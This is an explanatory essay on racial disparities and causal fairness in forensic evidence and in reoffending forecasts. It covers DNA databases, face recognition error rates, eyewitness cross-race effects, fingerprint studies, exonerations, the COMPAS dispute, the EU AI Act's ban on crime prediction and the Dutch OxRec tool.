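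A field test can have the same error rate for everyone and still produce this pattern. Suppose officers test powder from 100 of every 10,000 innocent Black residents and 20 of every 10,000 innocent white residents, and the test wrongly reports drugs 5 percent of the time. Five innocent Black residents and one innocent white resident will then face false evidence. An audit of the test would not detect this disparity. Detecting the bias would require comparing the number of searches per resident with a measure of drug use that does not depend on the police, such as an anonymous survey.

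Searching a database creates a similar problem, because it can identify only people already on file. American investigators compare DNA from crime scenes with profiles in CODIS, a system that the FBI developed and that links local, state and national databases. Since 2017, CODIS profiles have covered twenty locations on the genome, and the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, calls the chance that two random people match at all twenty incredibly small. But a profile is usually there because of an earlier arrest or conviction. If police arrest members of one race more readily, the causal graph includes this path:

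race → earlier arrest → profile on file → match

The path bypasses the new crime. Murphy and Tong (2020), in *The Racial Composition of Forensic DNA Databases*, obtained records from states under freedom of information laws and made a separate estimate from each state's collection rules and population data. Both methods showed that authorities collected DNA from Black people at two to three times the rate for white people. Lasisi and Donadio (2025), in *Annual DNA collection from Murphy & Tong Study*, note that most of these data come from 2013 to 2016, that many states lacked full conviction data, and that states often failed to count Hispanic people. A newer collection, *National and state-level datasets of United States forensic DNA databases 2001–2025* (2025), gives racial composition only where states reported it.

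Suppose 10 percent of white residents and 25 percent of Black residents are on file, offenders are no more likely than anyone else to be on file, and 100 offenders of each race leave clear DNA. The search will identify 10 white offenders and 25 Black ones. All 35 are guilty, but the equation for guilty people in causal equal protection fails, as it did with the witnesses who testified only against Black people. Innocent Black residents are also 2.5 times as likely as innocent white residents to be exposed to a false match, although with a full DNA profile the risk is tiny for everyone.

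The disparity can affect people who have never been arrested. A partial match may suggest that a close relative of someone on file left the DNA, and investigators can then investigate the family.

To find out how much of the disparity in the database is due to biased policing, researchers would need to compare people who committed similar acts and see whose DNA the authorities collected. Comparing the database with the general population would not show this, since groups may also differ in how often they offend.

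### Recording it

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs. Its *FRTE Demographics* separates faults in a photograph from faults in the program that processes it. If a camera underexposes dark-skinned people, programs more often fail to match two pictures of the same person. A traveler with dark skin may have to wait for a manual check, while a burglar on a dark security video may avoid identification. Photographing volunteers from each group with the same camera and lighting would show how large the effect is.

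Pulse oximeters can have a comparable fault. They clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through, so low oxygen causes a low reading. But skin pigment also absorbs light, which can distort the reading. If a device reads two points too high for patients with darker skin, it will show 91 percent when such a patient's true level is 89 percent, and a doctor who gives oxygen only for readings below 90 percent will not treat that patient.

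The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, says the evidence suggests some difference in pulse oximeters' accuracy between people with lighter and darker skin. Its announcement does not include figures on how often oximeters miss low oxygen in each group. In January 2025 the agency proposed new testing recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The recommendations do not bind manufacturers and were still a draft in April 2026.

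The tests would provide the data needed to find this kind of bias. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft asks manufacturers to test more people and to classify their skin with both a color scale and an objective measurement. Manufacturers would collect data from patients and from laboratory studies in which volunteers breathe less oxygen than normal. Researchers can then compare each reading with the oxygen in a blood sample taken at the same moment.

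### Reading faces

Eyewitnesses recognize faces of their own race more accurately than other faces, a pattern psychologists call the cross-race effect. According to *The impact of minority status on the cross-race effect*, the latest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) is a 2022 paper by Lee and Penrod that covers 234 studies. Participants recognized more of the faces they had seen before when those faces were of their own race, and they were less likely to mistake a new face for a familiar one. The average effect was moderate.

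An effect that is the same for witnesses of every race can still put a minority at greater risk. Suppose witnesses pick an innocent suspect 10 percent of the time if the suspect is of their own race and 15 percent of the time otherwise. If 85 percent of witnesses are white and 15 percent are Black, whatever the suspect's race, the average risk is 10.75 percent for innocent white suspects and 14.25 percent for innocent Black suspects. The gap would be smaller if witnesses more often shared the suspect's race.

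Staged crimes can reveal such errors because the researchers know who the culprit was. *The impact of race on assessor's ability to differentiate accurate and inaccurate* (2025) describes a mock crime study with 209 participants, after which other participants judged the resulting same-race and cross-race identifications. Researchers can therefore study how witnesses read a face separately from how others later assess those witnesses.

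A face recognition program gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. For NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), testers used photographs of more than 650,000 people from eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia to search a collection of about 350,000. They set each program's threshold so that about 0.2 percent of searches for eastern European women who were not in the collection produced a wrong match. At that threshold, one program's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40 percent. For another program, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for eastern European women.

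Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the collection held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 eastern European women, and a larger group offers more chances for a wrong match. Adjusting for group size leaves a gap of about 60-fold. Poor photography probably doesn't explain the rest, because the search photographs were of high quality. NIST blames developers who do not train their programs on diverse faces or aim for equal false positive rates. In its 2019 tests, false positive rates had already varied by factors of 10 to more than 100, while misses often varied by a factor of less than 3.

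*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports results for comparisons of just two photographs. When the photographs showed different people of the same sex, age group and country, one program from 2023 wrongly matched them about once in 16,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about once in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

The number of false matches also depends on who is on file and whom the police search for. NIST illustrates this with a collection of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If a program confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, then 1,000 searches for women who are not on file will produce about 200 wrong matches, and 1,000 such searches for men will produce about 8. In a police search, the person at risk is often an innocent person on file. If the share of people on file were three times as high in one group as in another, and the program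 confused that group's members ten times as often, an innocent member of that group would be 30 times as likely to be falsely matched, given equal numbers of searches for offenders from each group.

Police often use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the offender is not on file, every face on the list belongs to someone else, and an officer has to rule them all out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed such misidentifications. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although security footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

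### Reading fingerprints

The latest large test of fingerprint examiners was a black-box study, in which researchers record examiners' answers without studying how they reach them. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) report 14,224 answers from 156 examiners in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons*. Each examiner received 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 pairs from different people, which the researchers found by searching an FBI database for similar prints.

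| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One examiner made most of the wrong identifications, and no two examiners made the same mistake. An innocent person's risk may therefore depend more on who examines the print than on the average error rate.

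These rates combine the prints of everyone in the study, so they do not show whether examiners make more mistakes with one group's prints than another's. The study was also too small to test this. The prints from crime-scene-like surfaces came from 150 fingers, but *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) explains that those fingers belonged to only 23 people. To test for group differences, researchers would need many people from each group, and prints of comparable quality so that they could distinguish mistakes in reading from the effects of poor traces.

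### What exonerations can establish

Laboratory tests measure errors under known conditions, while exonerations reveal errors that courts actually made. Of the 3,200 exonerations that Gross and colleagues examined, 53 percent involved Black people, who make up 13.6 percent of the population, and 33 percent involved white people, who make up 59.3 percent. The rate per resident is therefore seven times as high for Black people:

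(53/13.6) ÷ (33/59.3) = 7

Gross and colleagues conclude that innocent Black Americans are about seven times as likely as innocent white Americans to be wrongly convicted. But the number of exonerations depends on how often wrongful convictions are discovered as well as how often they happen. If wrongful convictions of Black people were twice as likely to be discovered as those of white people, the true ratio would be about 3.5. They would have to be seven times as likely to be discovered to explain the whole disparity, which seems implausible. Black people exonerated of murder spent an average of three years longer in prison than their white counterparts, and for sexual assault the gap was more than four years. This gives some reason to think mistakes about Black defendants are harder to correct.

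The figures are less reliable for particular crimes. Gross and colleagues put the ratio for drug crimes at 19, but three quarters of the drug exonerations (416 of 554) come from the tests in Harris County and the cases in which police framed people. Few other places retested drugs after guilty pleas, so nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unnoticed elsewhere. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about the national rate, although it is good evidence about the Harris County and framing cases.

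A disparity also doesn't show which stage went wrong. For murder, the ratio is about 7.5. Gross and colleagues estimate that Black people convicted of murder are 80 percent more likely to be innocent than others convicted of it. Together, these figures suggest that the number of murder convictions contributes a factor of roughly 4, and a higher share of mistakes among them contributes a factor of 1.8. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the disparity to the high homicide rate in Black communities, which leads police to investigate more Black suspects, innocent as well as guilty. The disparity can therefore arise even if every witness and laboratory is equally accurate for all groups. An innocent man who becomes a suspect because of murders other people committed still faces extra risk, and causal equal protection counts that risk if his race contributed to it.

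The evidence for sexual assault points more clearly to one stage, eyewitness identification. Of 207 Black people exonerated of this crime, 128 had been convicted of raping white women, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to 101 of those convictions. The cross-race effect predicts such errors, but Gross and colleagues also found that police had deliberately influenced some of the identifications. To separate the two causes, researchers would need records of how police ran each lineup, including lineups in which the witness picked nobody.

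### Choosing a repair

A more accurate instrument can reduce errors without requiring a court to treat defendants differently by race. DNA testing has done this in rape cases. Gross and colleagues believe that testing before trial has prevented hundreds or thousands of wrongful convictions, mostly of Black men accused of raping white women. Of the men convicted of rape in the previous 12 years, they found only two who had been misidentified and later exonerated. Exonerations come an average of 11.6 years after conviction, so many recent mistakes would not yet have surfaced, and the low number is limited evidence. The mechanism is still convincing, because a DNA test can clear a suspect even if a witness has misidentified him.

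New instruments take time to replace old ones. Undark (2025) reports that the FDA's draft would let manufacturers of oximeters already on sale submit test results, and that the agency would publish a list of devices it had reviewed. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarizes a critique by Michael Lipnick and other researchers, who welcome the draft but warn of unintended consequences. They note that the first reports of oximeter problems with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago.

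Police departments can choose a face recognition program with smaller gaps between groups, or raise the threshold for a match. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. The program then needs no information about anyone's race, but it will miss more offenders from every group. A higher threshold also has no effect on searches that return the most similar faces regardless of score.

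Where errors remain, a court can use error rates for the relevant group. Suppose the program that Grother describes recognizes 95 percent of true matches. Its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32,000. If the defendant and the other possible offenders are all Nigerian women over 65, the correct false match rate is 1 in 72 and the ratio is about 68. Jurors who relied on the overall rate would overstate the strength of the evidence by a factor of more than 400. Correct ratios do not guarantee equal risks of conviction, as the shoe size example showed. For fingerprints, the black-box study does not include the group rates needed to calculate them.

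A group average may also be wrong about an individual witness. *Creating a cross-race effect inventory to postdict eyewitness accuracy* describes a questionnaire intended to estimate how accurately a particular witness identifies people of another race. If it proved reliable, a court could discount testimony because the witness is bad at this task rather than because of the defendant's race. Similarly, an examiner can give less weight to a smudged print or an underexposed photograph, whoever the suspect is. This approach avoids much of the legal difficulty of a race-conscious discount, but it works only if the court can observe what causes the errors.

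Excluding the evidence makes sense when a better test is available or the error rate is unknown and probably high. A court could refuse guilty pleas that rest on a field test until a laboratory confirms the result. This would have prevented many of the wrongful convictions in Harris County. Police could treat a face match as a lead that never justifies an arrest by itself. A general ban on imperfect traces would go too far, because the same kinds of evidence can clear innocent people.

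None of these measures changes who is on file. Deleting the DNA profiles of people with no convictions would reduce the effect of unequal arrests, but not of unequal convictions. Collecting DNA from every resident would close the gap, but it would also put millions of people suspected of no crime into a police database.

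## Forecasting reoffending when all the evidence is predictive

A future offense has left no traces such as footprints, witnesses or DNA, so none of the evidence about whether a defendant will reoffend is diagnostic of that offense. A forecaster can use possible causes of offending, such as unemployment, or signs of a present condition that may lead to offending, such as a hostile attitude. A trial court worried about predictive evidence can ask for traces of the crime instead, but a judge deciding whom to release cannot.

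Many American judges use software to help make this decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60 percent of the U.S. population lives in places that use risk assessment tools before trial.

### What goes into a risk score

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reports that none of the questions is about race. Some ask whether a parent went to prison or how many of the defendant's friends use illegal drugs. Others ask for opinions, such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal.

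The typical inputs to such tools have different places in a causal graph, and race or class can affect them in different ways.

| Input | Likely causal structure | How race or class may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Age | youth → offending | Groups may differ in average age, but race does not make anyone younger |
| Employment | unemployment → offending | Employers may discriminate |
| Prior arrests | arrests ← earlier offenses ← lasting hardship or disposition → new offense | Police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily |
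| Attitude questions | answer ← attitude → offending | Poverty or treatment by the police may shape the attitude |

Attitude questions involve reasoning in both directions, because the answer is diagnostic of the attitude and the attitude is predictive of the offense. A questionnaire could detect hostile attitudes equally well in every group and still forecast reoffending with unequal error rates, since hostility may be more common in one group and many hostile people never reoffend. Unlike a burglar who has already left a fingerprint, a defendant filling out a questionnaire can also guess which answer will help and give it.

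### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. It opened with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when a woman ran after her. COMPAS rated her high risk, but two years later she had no new charges. It gave a low rating to a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and had earlier convictions for armed robbery. He later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse.

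Two cases are weak evidence, because even a well-calibrated score is often wrong about individuals. Comparing thousands of scores with arrests over the next two years provided stronger evidence. In the counts ProPublica published with the article, "higher risk" means a medium or high rating.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
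| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings followed by rearrest | 63% | 59% |
| Share rearrested | 51% | 39% |

Angwin and colleagues concluded that the COMPAS software was biased against Black people. Among defendants who were not rearrested, it had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a rating meant about the same thing for both races. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were rearrested, so the ratings did not overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

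Both sets of figures were right, and the impossibility theorem explains how they could be. Chouldechova's formula also shows where the gap in false positive rates came from. The rate is the odds of rearrest, times the number of wrong flags per correct flag, times the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged. Dividing the Black figure by the white figure for each factor gives

1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38 = 1.91

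The largest factor, 1.63, reflects the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. The factor of 1.38 comes from COMPAS flagging 72 percent of the Black defendants who were rearrested and 52 percent of the white ones. The factor of 0.85 partly offsets the other two, because flags on Black defendants were right slightly more often.

Given the direction of causation, we would expect this pattern from an unbiased forecast. As with the lender who flagged people for losing their jobs, the ratings are roughly calibrated, and the error rates differ because risk factors are more common in one group. The gap in false positive rates therefore does not show that COMPAS would have rated a white defendant with the same answers differently. But the calibration figures do not show that COMPAS is unbiased either, because they measure how well it predicts arrests rather than reoffending.

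### Rearrest and reoffending

Heavy policing can raise both a person's score and their chance of being "right" about it:

prior arrests ← policing → rearrest

Suppose 1,000 released defendants live in each of two neighborhoods, and 400 in each commit a new offense. Police catch 60 percent of the offenders in the first neighborhood, which they patrol heavily, and 30 percent in the second. The records will show 240 rearrests in the first and 120 in the second. A tool calibrated to those records will estimate average risks of 24 and 12 percent, although the true risk is 40 percent in both places.

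Checking the tool against later arrests would not reveal the mistake, because the errors in the input and the outcome run in the same direction. The police also recorded more of the earlier offenses in the first neighborhood, so its residents have longer records, and people with longer records are in fact rearrested more often.

The false positive rates are unreliable for the same reason. Some people without a rearrest did reoffend, 280 of 880 in the second neighborhood and 160 of 760 in the first, so flagging them would have been correct.

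A fairly small difference in policing could account for the gap in Broward County, where the rearrest rate was about 1.3 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If both groups reoffended equally often, police would have caught Black reoffenders about 30 percent more often than white ones. The true reoffending rate would then have been at least 51 percent in both groups, since some offenders presumably escaped arrest. The Broward figures cannot show whether this happened.

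Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the answer depends on the crime. For drug offenses, a 30 percent difference is easy to believe, because Gross and colleagues report much larger arrest disparities. For violent crime, by contrast, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied police records of violent offenses in 16 states from 2007 to 2016 and found that both the size and the direction of the racial gap in the chance of arrest varied with the circumstances of the crime.

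A developer who divided every Black defendant's arrest count by the same number would therefore correct some records and distort others. Counting only violent rearrests would avoid the problem with drug enforcement, but the tool would forecast a narrower and rarer outcome. Counting only convictions would remove some mistaken arrests but would still miss offenses that police never discovered.

### Holding a future offense fixed

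At a trial, causal equal protection can separate an unfair predictor from an honest trace, because making everyone innocent by intervention removes the traces that they left as offenders. In a forecast, the inputs already exist. Making it the case that nobody will reoffend leaves every score as it was. If C = 1 is a high-risk rating, A is the group and Y is a future offense, then

P(C = 1 | do[A = a], do[Y = 0]) = P(C = 1 | do[A = a], do[Y = 1]) = P(C = 1 | do[A = a])

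The equations for people who will reoffend and for people who will not are now the same. Both require that changing a person's group make no difference, on average, to the chance of a high-risk rating.

In Broward County, COMPAS gave higher-risk ratings to 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. If race caused the whole difference, through hiring, housing and policing, COMPAS fails the test by 24 percentage points. If part of the difference came from something race does not cause, such as average age, the gap under the test would be smaller. A tool whose inputs are shaped by race or class will fail unless another influence happens to cancel the effect.

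A forecast is made before any new crime happens, so race cannot influence the score through that crime. The test therefore permits no influence of race on the score, which makes it a causal version of demographic parity. Even a perfect forecast would fail the test if race affected who reoffends.

Di Bello and colleagues tested their principle only on trials and left open how far it extends to other decisions. They could accept its strict result for forecasts by arguing that nobody has yet done anything to justify treating the groups differently. But a judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial is supposed to respond to risk. If the groups' risks really differ, a principle that disregards the difference conflicts with that purpose. The principle doesn't create this conflict at trial, because the court can still convict everyone who is guilty.

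### Responses to an unequal forecast

Officials could drop the inputs that race or class influences most. This is easy to explain to a defendant, who may reasonably object to staying in jail partly because of a low income or a poor neighborhood. But the remaining inputs can carry the same influence, as arrest records do when police patrol poor neighborhoods more heavily. Accuracy can also fall. It fell slightly when Zhang and Bareinboim left out prior convictions and removed most direct discrimination.

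Dropping an input can also hurt the people it would have helped. Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women reoffend, and four fifths of these defendants are men. A tool that does not use sex as an input will estimate everyone's risk in this group at 36 percent, which overstates the women's risk by 16 percentage points.

Another option is to keep the inputs and adjust the scores or thresholds by group. If researchers knew that police caught one group's offenders 30 percent more often, adjusting for the difference would correct a measurement error and make the estimates of reoffending both more accurate and fairer. In practice, the right correction varies by crime and place. An adjustment meant only to equalize error rates can lead a judge to release one defendant and detain another with the same true risk. In the United States, a race-based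 threshold would also face strict scrutiny.

Officials might instead accept the unfairness for the sake of accuracy. Victims of preventable crimes also have a claim to protection, and some of them belong to the group with the higher scores. The decision also depends on what would replace the tool. Liu and colleagues call the procedure that an organization would follow without a predictive model the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which in this case is the judge's discretion. A judge may weigh a criminal record and a job just as a tool does, but less consistently and without leaving figures that anyone can check.

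However, the gain in accuracy can be modest. COMPAS ratings matched the rearrest record for 65 percent of the defendants in Broward County. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been correct for 53 percent of them.

Profiles may also be less objectionable in forecasts than at trial. A pretrial judge assesses only the general risk of an offense, so it does not matter that a profile provides no definite evidence about a particular burglary. But the other complaint against profiles still applies. A defendant who would not have reoffended can object to facing a higher risk of detention than someone from a richer family, especially since the law presumes both of them innocent of the current charge.

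Using forecasts to offer help would make mistakes less harmful. A person who wrongly receives a high rating might get an unnecessary offer of job training instead of a month in jail. Unequal error rates would still matter, but the disadvantaged group could change. COMPAS gave low ratings to 48 percent of the white defendants who were rearrested and 28 percent of the Black defendants who were. If only people with higher ratings received help, white defendants who needed it would miss out more often.

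A risk score is also a poor guide to who would benefit from help. Suppose a program would lower one person's risk of reoffending from 70 to 65 percent and another's from 40 to 15 percent. Choosing by risk would give the place to the first person, although the program would reduce the second person's risk by five times as much. Some help is also a burden, because compulsory meetings with a supervising officer can take up working hours and missing one can lead to jail. If the reason for tolerating errors is that the offer does no harm, the offer should be voluntary.

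### Forecasts that change the outcome

To choose between detention, supervision and release, a judge needs to know what would happen under each option. Most forecasts do not estimate this. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem in medicine with a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay out of the hospital. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because those in the data had received intensive hospital care that worked. Sending new asthma patients home based on these predictions would have removed the treatment that kept the risk low.

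The same thing can happen with supervision. Suppose 50 out of every 100 defendants with serious records would reoffend if released without conditions, but only 20 would do so under close supervision. If judges have always supervised these defendants, the data will show a risk of 20 percent. A judge who takes this to be a low risk and drops the supervision will see 50 reoffend. The forecast P(Y = 1 | X), where X stands for the inputs, was accurate under the old policy, but the judge needed two other numbers:

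P(Y = 1 | X, do[release]) and P(Y = 1 | X, do[supervise])

Van Geloven and colleagues call estimates of this kind prediction under interventions. Adding the treatment to an ordinary model as an input does not produce them. In a New Zealand model of heart disease, a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication has a five-year risk of 15 percent. Changing the entry for medication to "no" lowers the estimate to 11 percent. Stopping the medication would not make her safer. The estimate falls because people who take it tend to have had worse health to begin with. Similarly, supervised defendants may reoffend more often than unsupervised ones because judges chose the riskier people for supervision.

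Restricting the data to people who received one treatment does not solve the problem either. A review of models for a form of life support found that all 58 studies included only patients who had received it, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Risk tools have the same gap, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. The defendants whom judges released may have seemed safer for reasons missing from the data, such as a supportive parent in the courtroom.

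Randomly assigning people to treatments would remove this difference, but courts can rarely detain people at random. Without random assignment, researchers need to measure everything that influenced both the judge's choice and later offending, or argue that whatever they missed does not matter.

When officials act on a forecast, they change the data used to judge it. If supervision prevents an offense, a correct warning will look like a false positive, as with the tutored students in Coston and colleagues' example. Detention may have the opposite effect. If a defendant loses a job while in jail and later steals as a result, the high score will seem correct, although acting on it helped cause the theft.

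Liu and colleagues recommend evaluating a prediction tool as a change in policy. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 percent after the state adopted an algorithmic assessment in 2017, but caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms. Judges can also ignore a score they disagree with, and then its accuracy makes no difference. California voters rejected a similar plan after advocacy groups raised concerns about inaccuracy and bias.

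A new pilot in Michigan raises the same problem inside prisons. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state planned to start testing a system on December 1, 2026, that uses continuously updated data to forecast violence by prisoners. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organization, helped develop it. Officials expect its forecasts to be about 30 percent more accurate than the current ones, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure.

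The forecasts will help determine each prisoner's security level, which affects supervision, movement and access to activities such as vocational training. A prisoner in a stricter unit may have fewer chances to attack anyone, or may become more violent after losing a place in a class. Either way, later violence will partly reflect the classification. To find out whether the system makes prisons safer, Michigan would have to check its forecasts and also compare similar prisons with and without it.

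### The European ban on predicting crime

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forecasts of individual crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only when three conditions are all met: someone supplies an AI system for this purpose or uses one, the system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offense, and the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their behavior or economic situation.

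The reason given in the Act is that people should be judged on their actual behavior. The ban therefore does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add that a system falls outside the word "solely" only if the other elements are real, substantial and meaningful, so a token signature from an official should not be enough.

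This line differs from the one between predictive and diagnostic evidence, as several cases show.

| Use of an AI system | Causal direction | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an investigator assess a suspect whose shoes match a print | Diagnostic | Outside the ban |
| Flagging someone in a crowd who seems to be preparing a crime, for an officer to assess | Predictive | Outside the ban |
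| Forecasting theft from a personality profile alone | Predictive | Banned |
| Forecasting which streets will have burglaries, without profiling individuals | Predictive | Outside the ban |
| Estimating reoffending as one part of a probation officer's assessment | Predictive | Usually outside the ban, but high-risk |

The second case comes from the guidelines. Preparation comes before a crime, so it is predictive, but it is also tied to one time and place. The exception is therefore closer to the distinction between case-specific evidence and profiles, which also explains why courts admit motives. The street forecast is allowed for a different reason: the ban protects individuals from predictions about them, and the forecast is about a place. Such a forecast can still send more officers to a poor neighborhood and so add to its residents' arrest records.

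Reoffending tools fit the exception badly because no facts are directly linked to an offense that has not happened, unless the person is already preparing it. A prior conviction is an objective and verifiable fact, but it is linked to the old offense. These tools stay lawful mainly because a probation officer or judge also considers other information. In practice, the word "solely" distinguishes a score that determines the decision from one that only informs it, though both may use the same inputs.

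Systems outside the ban can still count as high-risk, in which case they must meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and transparency. These requirements were due to apply to reoffending tools from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. The amendment left the ban on crime prediction unchanged. Until the new date, officials may use a reoffending tool that advises a human even if it doesn't meet these requirements, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

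The amendment also widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A developer must show that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterward. A probation service could then compare error rates across ethnic groups, but it still could not tell how many offenses the police had missed in each group.

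### OxRec in the Netherlands

Dutch probation officers used the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec) about 44,000 times a year when advising prosecutors and judges. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) found that someone had swapped formulas in the software, so it had never predicted reoffending accurately. According to the inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the risk was wrong in about a quarter of the recommendations, or about 11,000 a year if each use led to one recommendation. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the estimates were often too low. Many of the errors would therefore have favored defendants and somewhat reduced public safety.

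A routine comparison of the scores with later reconvictions, or with the scores that the published formula should give, could have revealed this fault years earlier without a causal graph.

The inspectorate's other complaint, that some of the inputs could lead to discrimination, is harder to resolve. OxRec's designers had a statistical reason to include neighborhood, income and education, since all three correlate with reoffending. But discrimination in hiring or housing can affect all three, so a tool that relies on them will generally fail causal equal protection. Correcting the formulas would make the scores more accurate but would not remove the influence of discrimination. The probation services paused OxRec when the report came out and began looking for discriminatory elements.

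Lawyers also dispute whether OxRec is artificial intelligence at all. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, explain that OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating how long patients will survive. Its designers chose the risk factors, then used the method to calculate each factor's weight from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The inspectorate regards this as machine learning, because the program derived the relationship between risk factors and reoffending from examples with known outcomes. It therefore classed OxRec as a high-risk AI system. It decided that three other tools, which Dutch probation officers use to assess men convicted of sexual offenses, were not AI systems.

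Bijlsma and colleagues find the inspectorate's reasoning plausible but think the boundary is still unclear. Spam filters often use a method about as simple as Cox regression. Computer scientists call it machine learning, while criminologists may call a similar method statistics. The label has legal consequences because the Act's ban and its high-risk duties apply only to AI systems. An official who added up points for age and past convictions on paper would fall outside both, even if the total led to the same advice and exposed the same people to the same risk of error.
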